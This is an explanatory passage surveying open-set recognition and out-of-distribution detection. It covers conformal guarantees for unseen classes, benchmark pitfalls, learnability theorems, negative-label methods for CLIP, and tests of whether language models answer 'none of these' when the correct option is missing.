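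For unknown inputs there is no guarantee at all. A set of known labels can never contain the correct one, and nothing limits how often the set is non-empty. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, calculate what this does to the overall figure. If α is the error allowance and ν is the chance that the next input belongs to a class absent from the data, then

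probability that the set contains the correct label ≥ 1 − α − ν

With an allowance of 10 percent and a 5 percent chance of a new class, the guaranteed figure falls from 90 to 85 percent. If half of all inputs belong to new classes, the true figure can't exceed 50 percent.

### Estimating the chance of a new class

Both the choice of threshold and this last calculation require an estimate of how often new classes appear. I. J. Good published one in 1953, now called the Good–Turing estimate:

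chance that the next input belongs to a new class ≈ number of classes seen exactly once / number of inputs

Suppose the developers label 1,000 random uploads by what they show, and 30 classes, such as tax forms and bicycles, appear only once. The estimated chance that the next upload belongs to a class absent from all 1,000 is 30/1,000, or 3 percent. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) derives this formula by leaving out one input at a time. If the tax form is left out, it counts as new because none of the other 999 uploads shows one. The same is true of the other 29 uploads whose class appears only once, and of no others.

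The estimate is reliable only if the sample represents what users send. The app's training photographs don't, because the developers chose them by class. They show thousands of pizzas, quiches and salads and nothing else, so no class appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, however many selfies users upload.

Xie and colleagues build the estimate into conformal prediction. Their sets can include a "joker", a symbol that stands for every class not yet seen, and a set is correct for a new class if it contains the joker. The method leaves the joker out only when a test gives enough evidence against a new class. The simplest version of the test uses

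p-value = (number of classes seen exactly once + 1) / (number of inputs + 1)

For the 1,000 uploads, the p-value is 31/1,001, or about 0.031. If the developers allot a 5 percent error rate to missed new classes, they can leave the joker out of every set. If they allot 2 percent, they have to use the image itself. A better version of the test counts only the once-seen uploads that look at least as familiar as the new one, meaning at least as similar to classes seen two or more times. If none do, the p-value falls to 1/1,001 and the joker is left out. If 25 of the 30 do, the p-value is 26/1,001, or about 0.026, and the joker is included at the 2 percent rate.

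The researchers tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, aiming for sets that were correct 80 percent of the time. With few labeled photographs, many of the test faces belonged to people who did not appear in the labeled set, and ordinary conformal prediction missed the target. The version with the joker met the target at every sample size, from 2,000 to 6,000 photographs.

This guarantee covers new classes only as part of the overall average. If 3 percent of uploads belong to new classes and the total error allowance is 10 percent, the app could miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee. The method also tends to be cautious, because it divides the allowance among separate tests. The researchers choose that division from the data, a step their proof does not strictly cover. Like ordinary conformal prediction, the method assumes that future inputs come from the same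 stream as past ones, so it offers no protection if a new kind of upload suddenly becomes popular.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing estimate from classes that never appeared to conditions with too few examples for reliable predictions. Developers choose the minimum number of examples, and the method estimates how much of a system's use occurs under conditions with fewer. For the food app, the estimate could include dishes photographed by candlelight, whose correct label is on the list but which may be too rare in the training data for the app to recognize.

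## How well does detection work, and what limits it?

Recent detectors reject almost all unknown images in some tests and accept most of them in others. Rozumnyi and colleagues applied 21 detection scores to EVA02-L, the most accurate of eight ImageNet classifiers they compared, and tested them on 15 sets of unknown images. They built one of the sets from the 655 validation images they had confirmed had no correct label. The table shows the lowest FPR95 that any score achieved on seven of the sets.

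| Unknown images | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, assorted photographs | 5.8% |
| NINCO, photographs checked by hand | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, also checked by hand | 18.8% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard, classes similar to known ones | 33.1% |
| Unlisted objects from ImageNet's validation set | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best score for each set after seeing the results, which developers can't do without examples of unknown inputs. ViM did best on plants and SSB-hard, a version of the Mahalanobis distance did best on Textures and NINCO, and NECO did best on ImageNet-OOD.

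The last set has only 655 images, but chance can't explain its high figure. The standard error of a share estimated from n images is at most 1/(2√n), which is about 2 percentage points for this set. Larger networks don't solve the problem. Across the eight classifiers, each one's best FPR95 on this set ranged from 80.2 percent for ResNet-50 to 64.4 percent for DINOv3, which has about 260 times as many weights as ResNet-50.

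In the OpenOOD benchmark, plants, OpenImage-O and Textures are far unknowns, and NINCO and SSB-hard are near ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a CLIP-based detector did worse on near unknowns, as expected, with an FPR95 of 60.9 percent on NINCO and 18.2 percent on Textures. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the same method had an FPR95 of 37.3 percent on CIFAR-100 and zero on handwritten digits. For EVA02-L, however, Textures was slightly harder than NINCO. This can happen because OpenOOD's ImageNet sets were grouped by how well older detectors did on them.

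Detectors that work on photographs may also fail on other data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, the strongest detector had an average AUROC of 0.531, barely better than guessing. These models predict quantities rather than labels, so the result concerns unfamiliar inputs in general, not unknown classes.

### How test sets can mislead

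Researchers usually take ImageNet's validation images as the known inputs and collect unknown images elsewhere. Some reuse a whole dataset, such as Textures. Others take classes from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many classes outside the usual 1,000. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) did this for the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), introduced in *Open-Set Recognition*. SSB's hard ImageNet split has 49,000 images of classes similar to known ones. The bird and aircraft images used to test EGUR-A also came from SSB.

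Some of the "unknown" images in these tests show known objects. Suppose a test of the food app has 1,000 photographs labeled unknown, but 100 of them include a pizza that nobody noticed. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of known inputs, a perfect detector accepts about 95 of those pizzas. Its FPR95 is 9.5 percent instead of zero, and no improvement to the detector can lower it.

On the 11 sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues used without cleaning, the lowest FPR95 averaged 22.6 percent. On 2,715 images from those sets that annotators had checked for known objects, it was 12.2 percent. This suggests that overlooked known objects cause a large part of the apparent error, though the comparison is rough because the checked images don't represent all 11 sets in equal proportion. OpenOOD also excludes 1,305 images from the far unknowns for CIFAR because their content overlaps with known classes,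 according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

Detection looks easier than it is when the unknown images differ in style from the known ones. Even NINCO and ImageNet-OOD may have this problem, because their images didn't go through the process that produced the ImageNet validation set. The images in the set built by Rozumnyi and colleagues did, so that set avoids the problem. But it contains only images that ImageNet's original labelers mislabeled, and 358 of the 655 show something closely related to the class they were labeled as. The FPR95 on this set is 65 percent, but we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the lack of style clues and how much from the resemblance to known classes, and we can infer little from it about detection on selfies.

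A network may also have trained on the "unknown" classes. The developers of EVA02-L trained it on labeled images from ImageNet-21k, the source of both ImageNet-OOD and SSB-hard, before training it on the usual 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues found that networks with this earlier training were much better at detecting the images in ImageNet-OOD than others with nearly the same accuracy. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, likewise attributes part of the benefit of pretrained networks to overlap with its test images. Such training is useful to developers if it covers what their users upload, but a test result that depends on it does not show how well the detector would handle a class that is new to the network.

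### Do better classifiers detect unknowns better?

Vaze and colleagues compared networks of many designs and found that those with higher accuracy on known classes were generally better at open-set recognition. One plausible reason is that a network with more informative features can distinguish more things, including some that are not on its list of labels.

In a small experiment in *Open Horizons* (2025), Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues kept the features of three pretrained networks fixed and trained only a last layer on six CIFAR-10 classes. The unknown inputs were frogs, horses, ships and trucks. With confidence as the score, the AUROC was 0.60 for ResNet-50, 0.66 for the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny, and 0.84 for CLIP. The Mahalanobis distance was slightly worse than guessing with ResNet-50's features (0.48) but reached 0.88 with CLIP's. CLIP learned from a vast collection of captioned images,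 which probably included many frogs and trucks.

The link between accuracy and detection weakens among more accurate networks. Li and colleagues plotted ImageNet accuracy against the AUROC of confidence for 54 networks. The relationship was nearly linear at low and medium accuracy, but above about 75 percent, networks with similar accuracy differed much more in detection performance.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, studied a single network design so that differences in design could not affect the comparison. They tested 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, using 21 scores and eight sets of unknown images. Up to the 76.2 percent accuracy of the standard version, more accurate networks tended to detect unknowns better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Beyond that point the correlation was −0.08, so weak that accuracy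 was no longer a useful guide, although the researchers describe it as a decline.

They trace the decline to training methods that raise accuracy by altering the images, such as MixUp, which blends pairs of photographs and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another. Both narrow the range of the features and bring the largest logits closer together, so known and unknown inputs overlap more. Scores that depend on the size of certain features, such as ReAct, which caps unusually large ones, declined most. Most such scores performed at or near their best on the standard network, probably because researchers had developed them on it.

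Krumpl and colleagues also estimated that the type of unknown input explained 34 percent of the variation in AUROC, and the combination of network and score explained another 21 percent. A ranking of scores on one network is therefore a poor guide to which will work on another. These results also help reconcile earlier studies. Vaze and colleagues had varied the design of the network but tried only a few scores, while Wang, Vaze and Han later found a negative link on large benchmarks among networks trained with outlier exposure.

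### Better ranking with more confident errors

In the aircraft test by Chen and colleagues, who designed EGUR-A, stronger features made the classifier more accurate on known aircraft, but it also accepted a larger share of high-confidence unknowns. With the energy score, that share rose from 93 percent with ResNet-50 to 98 percent with DINOv2. This result seems to contradict Vaze and colleagues because the two studies measured different things.

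Suppose two networks each receive 100 known and 100 unknown inputs, and both accept anything with a confidence of at least 0.95.

| Confidence | Weaker network: known | Weaker network: unknown | Stronger network: known | Stronger network: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 80 | 10 | 80 |

The stronger network is better at ranking known inputs above unknown ones, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.62 for the weaker network, counting ties as half. This is mainly because it is confident about many more of the known inputs. But it also makes more confident mistakes. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, it accepts 18 of the 20 unknown inputs (90 percent), while the weaker network accepts 10 (50 percent).

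AUROC also averages over all unknown inputs, so it can rise even when detection gets worse for some of them. A network can become much better at rejecting selfies and house numbers while becoming more confident in labeling an unlisted aircraft as the listed one it most resembles. Developers who replace a network with a better one should therefore choose a new threshold and test it on near unknowns, such as unlisted aircraft.

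### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores measure the wrong quantities instead of the probability that an input belongs to a new class. Feature-based scores measure how far the input lies from the training data, and output-based scores measure how uncertain the network is about which known label fits.

Output-based scores can fail because a network may be uncertain about known inputs and confident about unknown ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several listed classes, so it is reasonable for a network to divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues found that output-based scores separated these photographs from the unknown images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The same scores did little better than guessing on striped textures, which match no ImageNet class but can still receive confident labels.

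The researchers tested 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. The average FPR95 was 66.5 percent for confidence and above 60 percent for the maximum logit, the energy score and a score based on entropy. On ImageNet-OOD, confidence had an FPR95 of 77 percent with ResNet-50 and 56 percent with the largest version of DINOv2. The results for EVA02-L show that other scores can do much better, at least on a network that has trained on related classes.

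Krumpl and colleagues measured the difference between the two kinds of doubt directly. They calculated how well each score separated unknown inputs from known inputs that the network labeled correctly, and from known inputs that it mislabeled. They also calculated how well each score separated correct labels from wrong ones when every input was known. The table shows the average AUROC for three scores. GRAM uses statistics of the features in many layers of the network.

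| Score | Unknown against correctly labeled | Unknown against mislabeled | Correctly labeled against mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Confidence scores often fail to distinguish a known input that is hard to label from an unknown one. GRAM is useless for predicting whether a label is right, but it separates unknown inputs from known ones equally well whether the known ones were labelled correctly or not. This supports Li and colleagues' criticism of output-based scores and shows that a detector can avoid that mistake. GRAM's averages include easy unknowns such as handwritten digits, so they don't show that it works well on unknown inputs that resemble the known classes.

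### The oracle test

To find out how much the features themselves limit detection, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates known from unknown images after learning from labeled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. They trained a separate oracle for each network and each set of unknown images, then tested it on images not used in training.

Even the oracles could not fully separate the harder sets. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle for the largest DINOv2 network had an AUROC of less than 0.95. The researchers overstate the limit when they call the remaining error irreducible and argue that no score based on the same features could remove it. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more of the images. GRAM can also use information from earlier layers that may be missing from the last one.

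The best ordinary scores did worse than the oracles, so the features contained information that the scores did not use. Li and colleagues traced much of this gap to irrelevant features. Suppose apple tarts differ from quiches on only 3 of a network's 500 features. The Mahalanobis distance combines all 500, and ordinary variation in the other 497 can hide the difference. Keeping only the combinations of features that best revealed a given set of unknowns raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average.

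However, choosing these features required examples of the unknown inputs, and keeping the features that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

Adding scores together doesn't reliably help. Li and colleagues put the confidence and the Mahalanobis distance on the same scale and added them. This improved detection on Textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

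Another approach is to train several networks, or estimate a range of plausible weights for one, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of an unknown input. This disagreement reflects uncertainty about the right weights, which shrinks with more training data from the known classes, even though the number of unknown classes stays the same. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training data.

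### A test on language

The researchers also tested BART, a language model that another team had trained on sentence pairs from the MultiNLI dataset. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3 percent accurate on MultiNLI. The researchers used SNLI, whose sentence pairs come from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, as unknown inputs. The FPR95 of four output-based scores was 95 to 96 percent on SNLI and 83 to 88 percent on QNLI.

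These figures are high, but SNLI is a poor test of the closed-world assumption. It uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so each pair has a correct label on the list and only the type of text has changed. A system that accepts these pairs and labels them correctly does what most users would want. QNLI is a better test because it has a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The high error on QNLI suggests that the problem affects text as well as images.

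### Why a density model does not settle the matter

If classifiers learn the wrong thing, developers could instead train a density model, which estimates how common each kind of input is among the known data, and reject inputs with low density. Li and colleagues show with a simple example why this can fail even if the model is perfect.

Suppose every input is a single number. Known inputs follow a normal distribution centered on 0, and unknown inputs follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

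| Input | Known density | Unknown density | Unknown / known |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.130 | 0.352 | 2.7 |

Under the density model, 1.5 looks far more normal than −3, because the density of known inputs is about 29 times higher at 1.5. But an input of −3 is almost certainly known, while 1.5 is more likely to be unknown if both kinds of input are equally common. The best detector uses the ratio in the last column, which Narasimhan and colleagues call R in their rejection rule. This ratio equals exp(2x − 2) for an input x, so lower numbers are more likely to be known, however far they are from 0.

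The best ranking is correct whenever a random known number is lower than a random unknown one, which gives an AUROC of 0.921. Ranking by the true density is correct when the known number is closer to 0 than the unknown one, which happens when the sum and difference of the two numbers have the same sign. They are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079², or 0.855. A model that wrongly placed the known data around −10 would do better than the true model, because it would give lower numbers a higher density throughout the relevant range.

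Ranking by the true density is sometimes the best possible choice, as it would be if half of the unknown inputs were centered on 2 and the other half on −2. The known data are the same in this case as in the one where density is the wrong score, so no amount of them can show which ranking to use.

The same conflict appeared with real images. Li and colleagues fitted bell curves to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50. As they deliberately made the fit worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately although it had never trained on them, and the score based on its reconstruction errors failed badly at detecting them. The same score did reasonably well on iNaturalist.

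A density model can also be too detailed. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundredth as common as each cat breed. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will then rate any dog as far more anomalous than any cat, although both are known. To detect other animals, a developer needs a model that ignores breeds, but detecting unlisted breeds requires one that distinguishes them.

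### When can detection be learned?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether any algorithm could learn to detect unknown inputs from known examples alone. They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own distribution of known inputs, distribution of unknown inputs and share of unknowns. Detection is learnable if there is an algorithm for which

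average error after training on n known examples − lowest possible error ≤ ε(n)

in every one of these situations, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The lowest possible error is that of the best classifier in the family under consideration, such as all networks of a certain size. Counting an unknown input as known is an error, and so is rejecting or mislabeling a known one.

Detection can fail this test because the same known data are compatible with many kinds of unknown input. Suppose apples range evenly from 6 to 9 cm, and half of the fruit that a sorter receives is unknown. If the unknown fruit are watermelons, the best sorter accepts everything from 6 to 9 cm and makes no errors. If they are oranges ranging evenly from 7 to 8 cm, the best sorter rejects everything in that range, including a third of the apples, and so misclassifies one sixth of all the fruit.

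The apples are the same in both towns, so an algorithm trained only on apples can't distinguish the two towns. If it accepts fruit between 7 and 8 cm, its error in the orange town is one half, which exceeds the lowest possible error by one third. If it rejects fruit in that range, its error in the watermelon town exceeds the lowest possible by one sixth. Accepting only part of the range still leaves an excess error of at least one ninth in one of the towns, however many apples the algorithm trains on.

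Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If all situations are possible, detection is not learnable for any family of classifiers that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. They prove a similar result for AUROC, so the difficulty does not come only from choosing a threshold.

Detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown inputs never overlap. However many apples the sorter trains on, there are gaps between their diameters. If it accepts fruit in the gaps, the unknown fruit might have exactly those diameters. If it rejects fruit in the gaps, it may reject nearly every new apple. Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap remains unlearnable for families with a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that a family can divide into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary classification,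 a finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning.

They also find that detection is learnable under some conditions, for example when there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but for color images of 32 by 32 pixels it has about 7,400 digits, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

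A more informative condition applies when the known inputs can have only finitely many distributions. For each of these, some single classifier must be close to the best possible both on the known inputs and on every distribution of unknowns that might accompany them. The fruit example violates this condition because no sorter can accept all the apples and reject all the oranges.

Unknown inputs are easier to detect when they are far from the known ones. Detection is learnable with a suitable family of classifiers if there is always a minimum distance between known and unknown inputs and all inputs lie within a bounded region. Fang and colleagues show that, under these conditions, the nearest-neighbor method of Sun and colleagues approaches the lowest possible error as the data grow. They say it is an open question whether detecting near unknowns is feasible, and conclude that nobody should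 expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Learning without a fixed number of examples

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that this definition is too strict. It requires that a number of examples set in advance be enough in every situation, which they call uniform learnability. Under their weaker, non-uniform version, the algorithm must still reach any desired accuracy with high probability, but the number of examples it needs can depend on the situation.

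Even under the weaker definition, detection is not learnable if the only assumption is that known and unknown inputs don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can guarantee an average error below α(1 − α) in all such situations, where α is the share of unknown inputs and only mistakes between known and unknown count. If 5 percent of inputs are unknown, this limit is 4.75 percent. Accepting every input gives an error of 5 percent, so in the worst case a detector can barely improve on that.

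Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension and always includes one that makes no errors. In the counterexample, each classifier accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. The right classifier makes no errors, but a learner can never tell from known examples which number to exclude.

Detection is easier if every unknown fruit differs in diameter from every possible apple by more than 0.5 cm and the developers know this. They can then accept a fruit only if its diameter is within 0.5 cm of a training apple's. This rule never accepts an unknown fruit, and it rejects fewer real apples as the training data grow. If apples could come in any number of widely separated sizes, no number of examples set in advance would always be enough, so detection is learnable only non-uniformly. If all apples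 fall within a range of known width, detection is also uniformly learnable.

Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results without requiring a gap between known and unknown inputs, as long as the two don't overlap and neither density changes too abruptly. Under these conditions, the density of unknown inputs can rise only gradually from zero near a known input, so few unknowns are very close to one. A detector can then accept a small area around each training example with little risk. This result covers some near unknowns, so it partly answers the question Fang and colleagues left open.

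The shape of the known data can also help. If the known inputs fill a region with no dents or holes, anything between training examples must also be known, so a detector can accept everything inside the outline they form. This fails if most known inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle, because an outline made of straight lines between a finite number of points on the edge leaves out the rest of the edge. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore also assume that known inputs are not concentrated on a boundary, which makes detection learnable in the non-uniform sense.

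Other positive results also depend on assumptions about the data. In *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morteza and Li (2022) prove guarantees that hold when the known data follow a mixture of bell curves. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because real data often have convenient properties that the impossibility theorems do not assume.

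Developers can't easily check whether their own data have these properties. To use the method that relies on the gap, they have to know the gap's size in advance, and the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. Most detectors also measure distance between features, so the gap has to exist in the features, where it barely existed for the cats and dogs.

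## Do models that read their labels as text notice when none fits?

The food app's labels are part of its last layer, so adding "apple tart" means photographing tarts and training the network again. Newer models read their labels as text, so a developer can add a class by typing its name. Language models also answer in their own words, so they could reply that nothing on the list fits.

### A typed list is still a list

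CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers. Training made the vectors of an image and its caption more similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. To classify a photograph, a developer writes a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of pizza". CLIP compares the photograph's vector with each phrase's vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It then divides the similarities by a small constant, the temperature, and applies softmax.

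If the phrases name only pizza, quiche and salad, the three probabilities sum to one even when the image is a selfie. CLIP's training data probably included many selfies, but CLIP can't answer "selfie" unless someone has typed the word. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, argue that a finite list of labels therefore brings back the closed-world assumption. A class is unknown to CLIP if the developer left it off the list, whereas an ordinary classifier's unknown classes are those missing from its training data.

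Researchers tested CLIP and five similar classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They ran each image twice, once with all 1,000 labels on the list and once with the image's own label removed, so that any answer in the second run counted as an error. Both runs used the same photographs, so a method for detecting missing labels couldn't succeed by picking up on differences in style. But many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been right.

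With the full list, CLIP labeled 62.1 percent of the images correctly. At the threshold that kept 95 percent of these correct answers, only 46.2 percent of the answers it accepted were right, so it also accepted about 34,300 (69 percent) of the 50,000 images whose label was missing. By the same calculation, LanguageBind, the best of the six models, accepted 53 percent of such images, using a score based on how evenly the probabilities were spread.

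Confidence was a better score than raw similarity to the best label for detecting inputs that fit none of the labels. For CLIP, the AUROC was 0.80 with confidence and 0.72 with similarity. Hendrycks and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary networks with many similar classes, where the largest logit did better than confidence.

### Listing everything else

Adding labels to cover more possible inputs can make a classifier worse. Miller and colleagues lengthened the ImageNet list with related nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. As the list grew, the classifiers became less accurate and worse at detecting unknown inputs.

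Another approach is to add meaningless strings such as "braxl" to the label list and treat an image as "unknown" if it matches one of them best. With 2,500 strings, the number of errors on images with a missing label fell from 50,000 to 22,872 for a classifier called ImageBind, but its accuracy with the full list fell from 76.8 to 68.4 percent. CLIP still made 35,092 errors and lost almost 5 points of accuracy. With 100 random vectors instead of strings, an object detector called Detic made no errors on missing classes, but its correct detections fell from 14,670 to 371.

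Real words work better if developers choose them carefully and use them only to compute a detection score. NegLabel, the method introduced in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), selects 10,000 WordNet words that are unlike the known labels. Its score is the share of the softmax probability that goes to known labels:

score = K / (K + N)

Here K is the sum of exp(similarity / temperature) over the known labels, and N is the same sum over the negative labels. The system still picks its answer from the known labels, so the negative labels can't change which label an accepted image gets.

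Suppose a selfie has similarities of 0.20 to "pizza", 0.18 to "quiche" and 0.17 to "salad". Dividing by the temperature, 0.01, gives 20, 18 and 17, so the confidence in "pizza" is 0.84. If the negative labels include "portrait", with a similarity of 0.27, the score falls to 0.001 and the app rejects the selfie.

CLIPN teaches CLIP a form of "no". According to *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023), it keeps CLIP's two networks unchanged and adds a copy of the text network, which it trains on negated phrases, so that a photograph of a pizza should match "no quiche" but not "no pizza". Training adjusts a set of vectors that stand in for the word "no". This training uses a large collection of captioned images, but *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) points out that developers can then apply the model to many kinds of image without further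 training.

*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods, using ImageNet's classes as the known labels. The table shows the FPR95 for plants and animals, for textures, and averaged over those two sets and two sets of scenes. NegPrompt learns its negative phrases from training images.

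| Method | Plants and animals | Textures | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence over the known labels | 32.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| CLIPN | 23.9% | 40.8% | 31.1% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| NegPrompt | 6.3% | 35.2% | 23.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | 1.8% | 38.7% | 22.4% |

NegLabel's result on plants and animals depends on the source of its negative labels. When Peng and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, NegLabel's FPR95 on that set rose from 1.9 to 65.4 percent, about twice the rate when using confidence without negative labels. A list of common words probably lacks the names of most of those species. Like the training examples for a background class, negative labels therefore work best when they happen to describe the unknown inputs.

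Negative labels are also less suited to near unknowns, because the usual selection rule discards words that are close to a known label. *NegAS* (2026), a method for object detectors, uses a language model to generate negative labels, then drops those that are too similar to known classes, such as "school bus" and "sofa". The food app might drop "tart" because it is too close to "quiche", and then have no negative label for rejecting an apple tart.

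### When negative labels reject known images

A negative label can also match a known image. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* gives the example of a triceratops photograph that matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than "triceratops". In other cases the correct label is the best match, but thousands of weak matches to negative labels together outweigh it. Suppose a pizza has a similarity of 0.28 to "pizza" and 0.19 to each of 10,000 negative labels. Each negative label contributes 0.0001 times as much as "pizza", but together they contribute 1.2 times as much, and the score falls to 0.45.

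NegLabel reduces this effect by dividing the words into 100 groups, scoring each group and averaging the scores. With 100 words in each group, the pizza's score is 0.99. But if "portrait" were the only word that fitted the selfie, the match would affect only one of the 100 scores, so the method relies on having many words that suit each unknown input.

Two of the 2026 papers try to choose or weight the words better. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* traces the triceratops error to the selection step, which compares words with other words even though CLIP learned to compare words with images. Its method instead compares each candidate word with the average image of each known class. It also learns from rejected images. On near unknowns, the two changes together raised AUROC by 5.5 percentage points over earlier methods but lowered FPR95 by only 2.1 points.

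Peng and colleagues keep the unsuitable words and correct for them. They assume that a share τ of the words mean nearly the same as some known label, and subtract the estimated effect of those words:

average for true negatives = (average for all words − τ × average for known-like words) / (1 − τ)

Each average is the mean of exp(similarity / temperature) for the image. The method imitates known-like words by adding a little random noise to the vectors of the known labels. The true value of τ is unknown, so the method sets it to 0.5. If the average is then 10 for all words and 16 for known-like words, the corrected average is (10 − 0.5 × 16) / 0.5, or 4.

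### Know-No: banking requests without the right label

A language model can reject a list of labels by writing "none of these", so it doesn't need a threshold or negative labels. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) introduced a benchmark called Know-No to test whether models do this. Models did three tasks, first with the correct answer on the list and then without it. One task was to match 1,000 requests from bank customers to a list of 77 intents. Another was to answer questions about children's stories, with four options each, and the third was to choose which of four equations belonged in a gap in a scientific paper.

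When the correct answer was missing, the researchers either listed "none of them" as an option, mentioned it in the instructions, or gave no hint. When they gave no hint, they checked the responses by hand, because the outputs sometimes included objections to the list or answers that weren't on it. The table shows the percentage of correct responses from GPT-4o (labeled GPT-4 in the paper's tables), which was OpenAI's leading model at the time.

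| Task | Answer listed | Removed, "none" as an option | Removed, "none" in the instructions | Removed, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking requests | 69.4 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Children's stories | 98.7 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 41.3 |
| Equations | 44.7 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Children's stories, people | 100 | 96 | 97 | 93 |

People noticed the missing answer almost every time, even without a hint, but only four took part, and they were tested only on the stories, the easiest task. The banking result is harder to interpret because many of the 77 intents overlap. The right label for a message reporting an unauthorized payment is probably "card payment not recognised", but when that label is removed, "pending card payment" still looks relevant. Some people might choose it too, but the study didn't test people on this task.

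These models are now more than two years old, but the benchmark showed that a model's high accuracy on a complete list of labels is a poor predictor of what it does when the right label is missing.

### A no-valid-option test in mathematics

Kim and Jung (October 2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ran a more careful version. They used ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard benchmark, because it is usually clear whether a mathematical answer is right. They removed the correct option and let each model choose one of the other nine or answer "ABSTAIN". They told the model to abstain if no option was correct, and that it would score 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and the researchers averaged the results of three runs.

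Removing the labeled answer sometimes leaves another correct answer on the list. In one question about the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, the labeled answer is 1:4, but another option is 15:60, which is the same ratio. The researchers excluded 72 questions with a possible second answer and 47 with a doubtful label, leaving 1,118. GPT-5 abstained on 82.5 percent of the full set of 1,237 questions and 88.4 percent of the filtered set, so about 40 percent of its apparent errors were on the excluded questions.

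The last column of the table covers only questions a model had reliably solved, meaning it chose the correct option in all three runs when that option was listed.

| Model | Correct with the answer listed | Abstained with it removed | Chose a wrong option on reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
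| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 89.0% | 8.6% |

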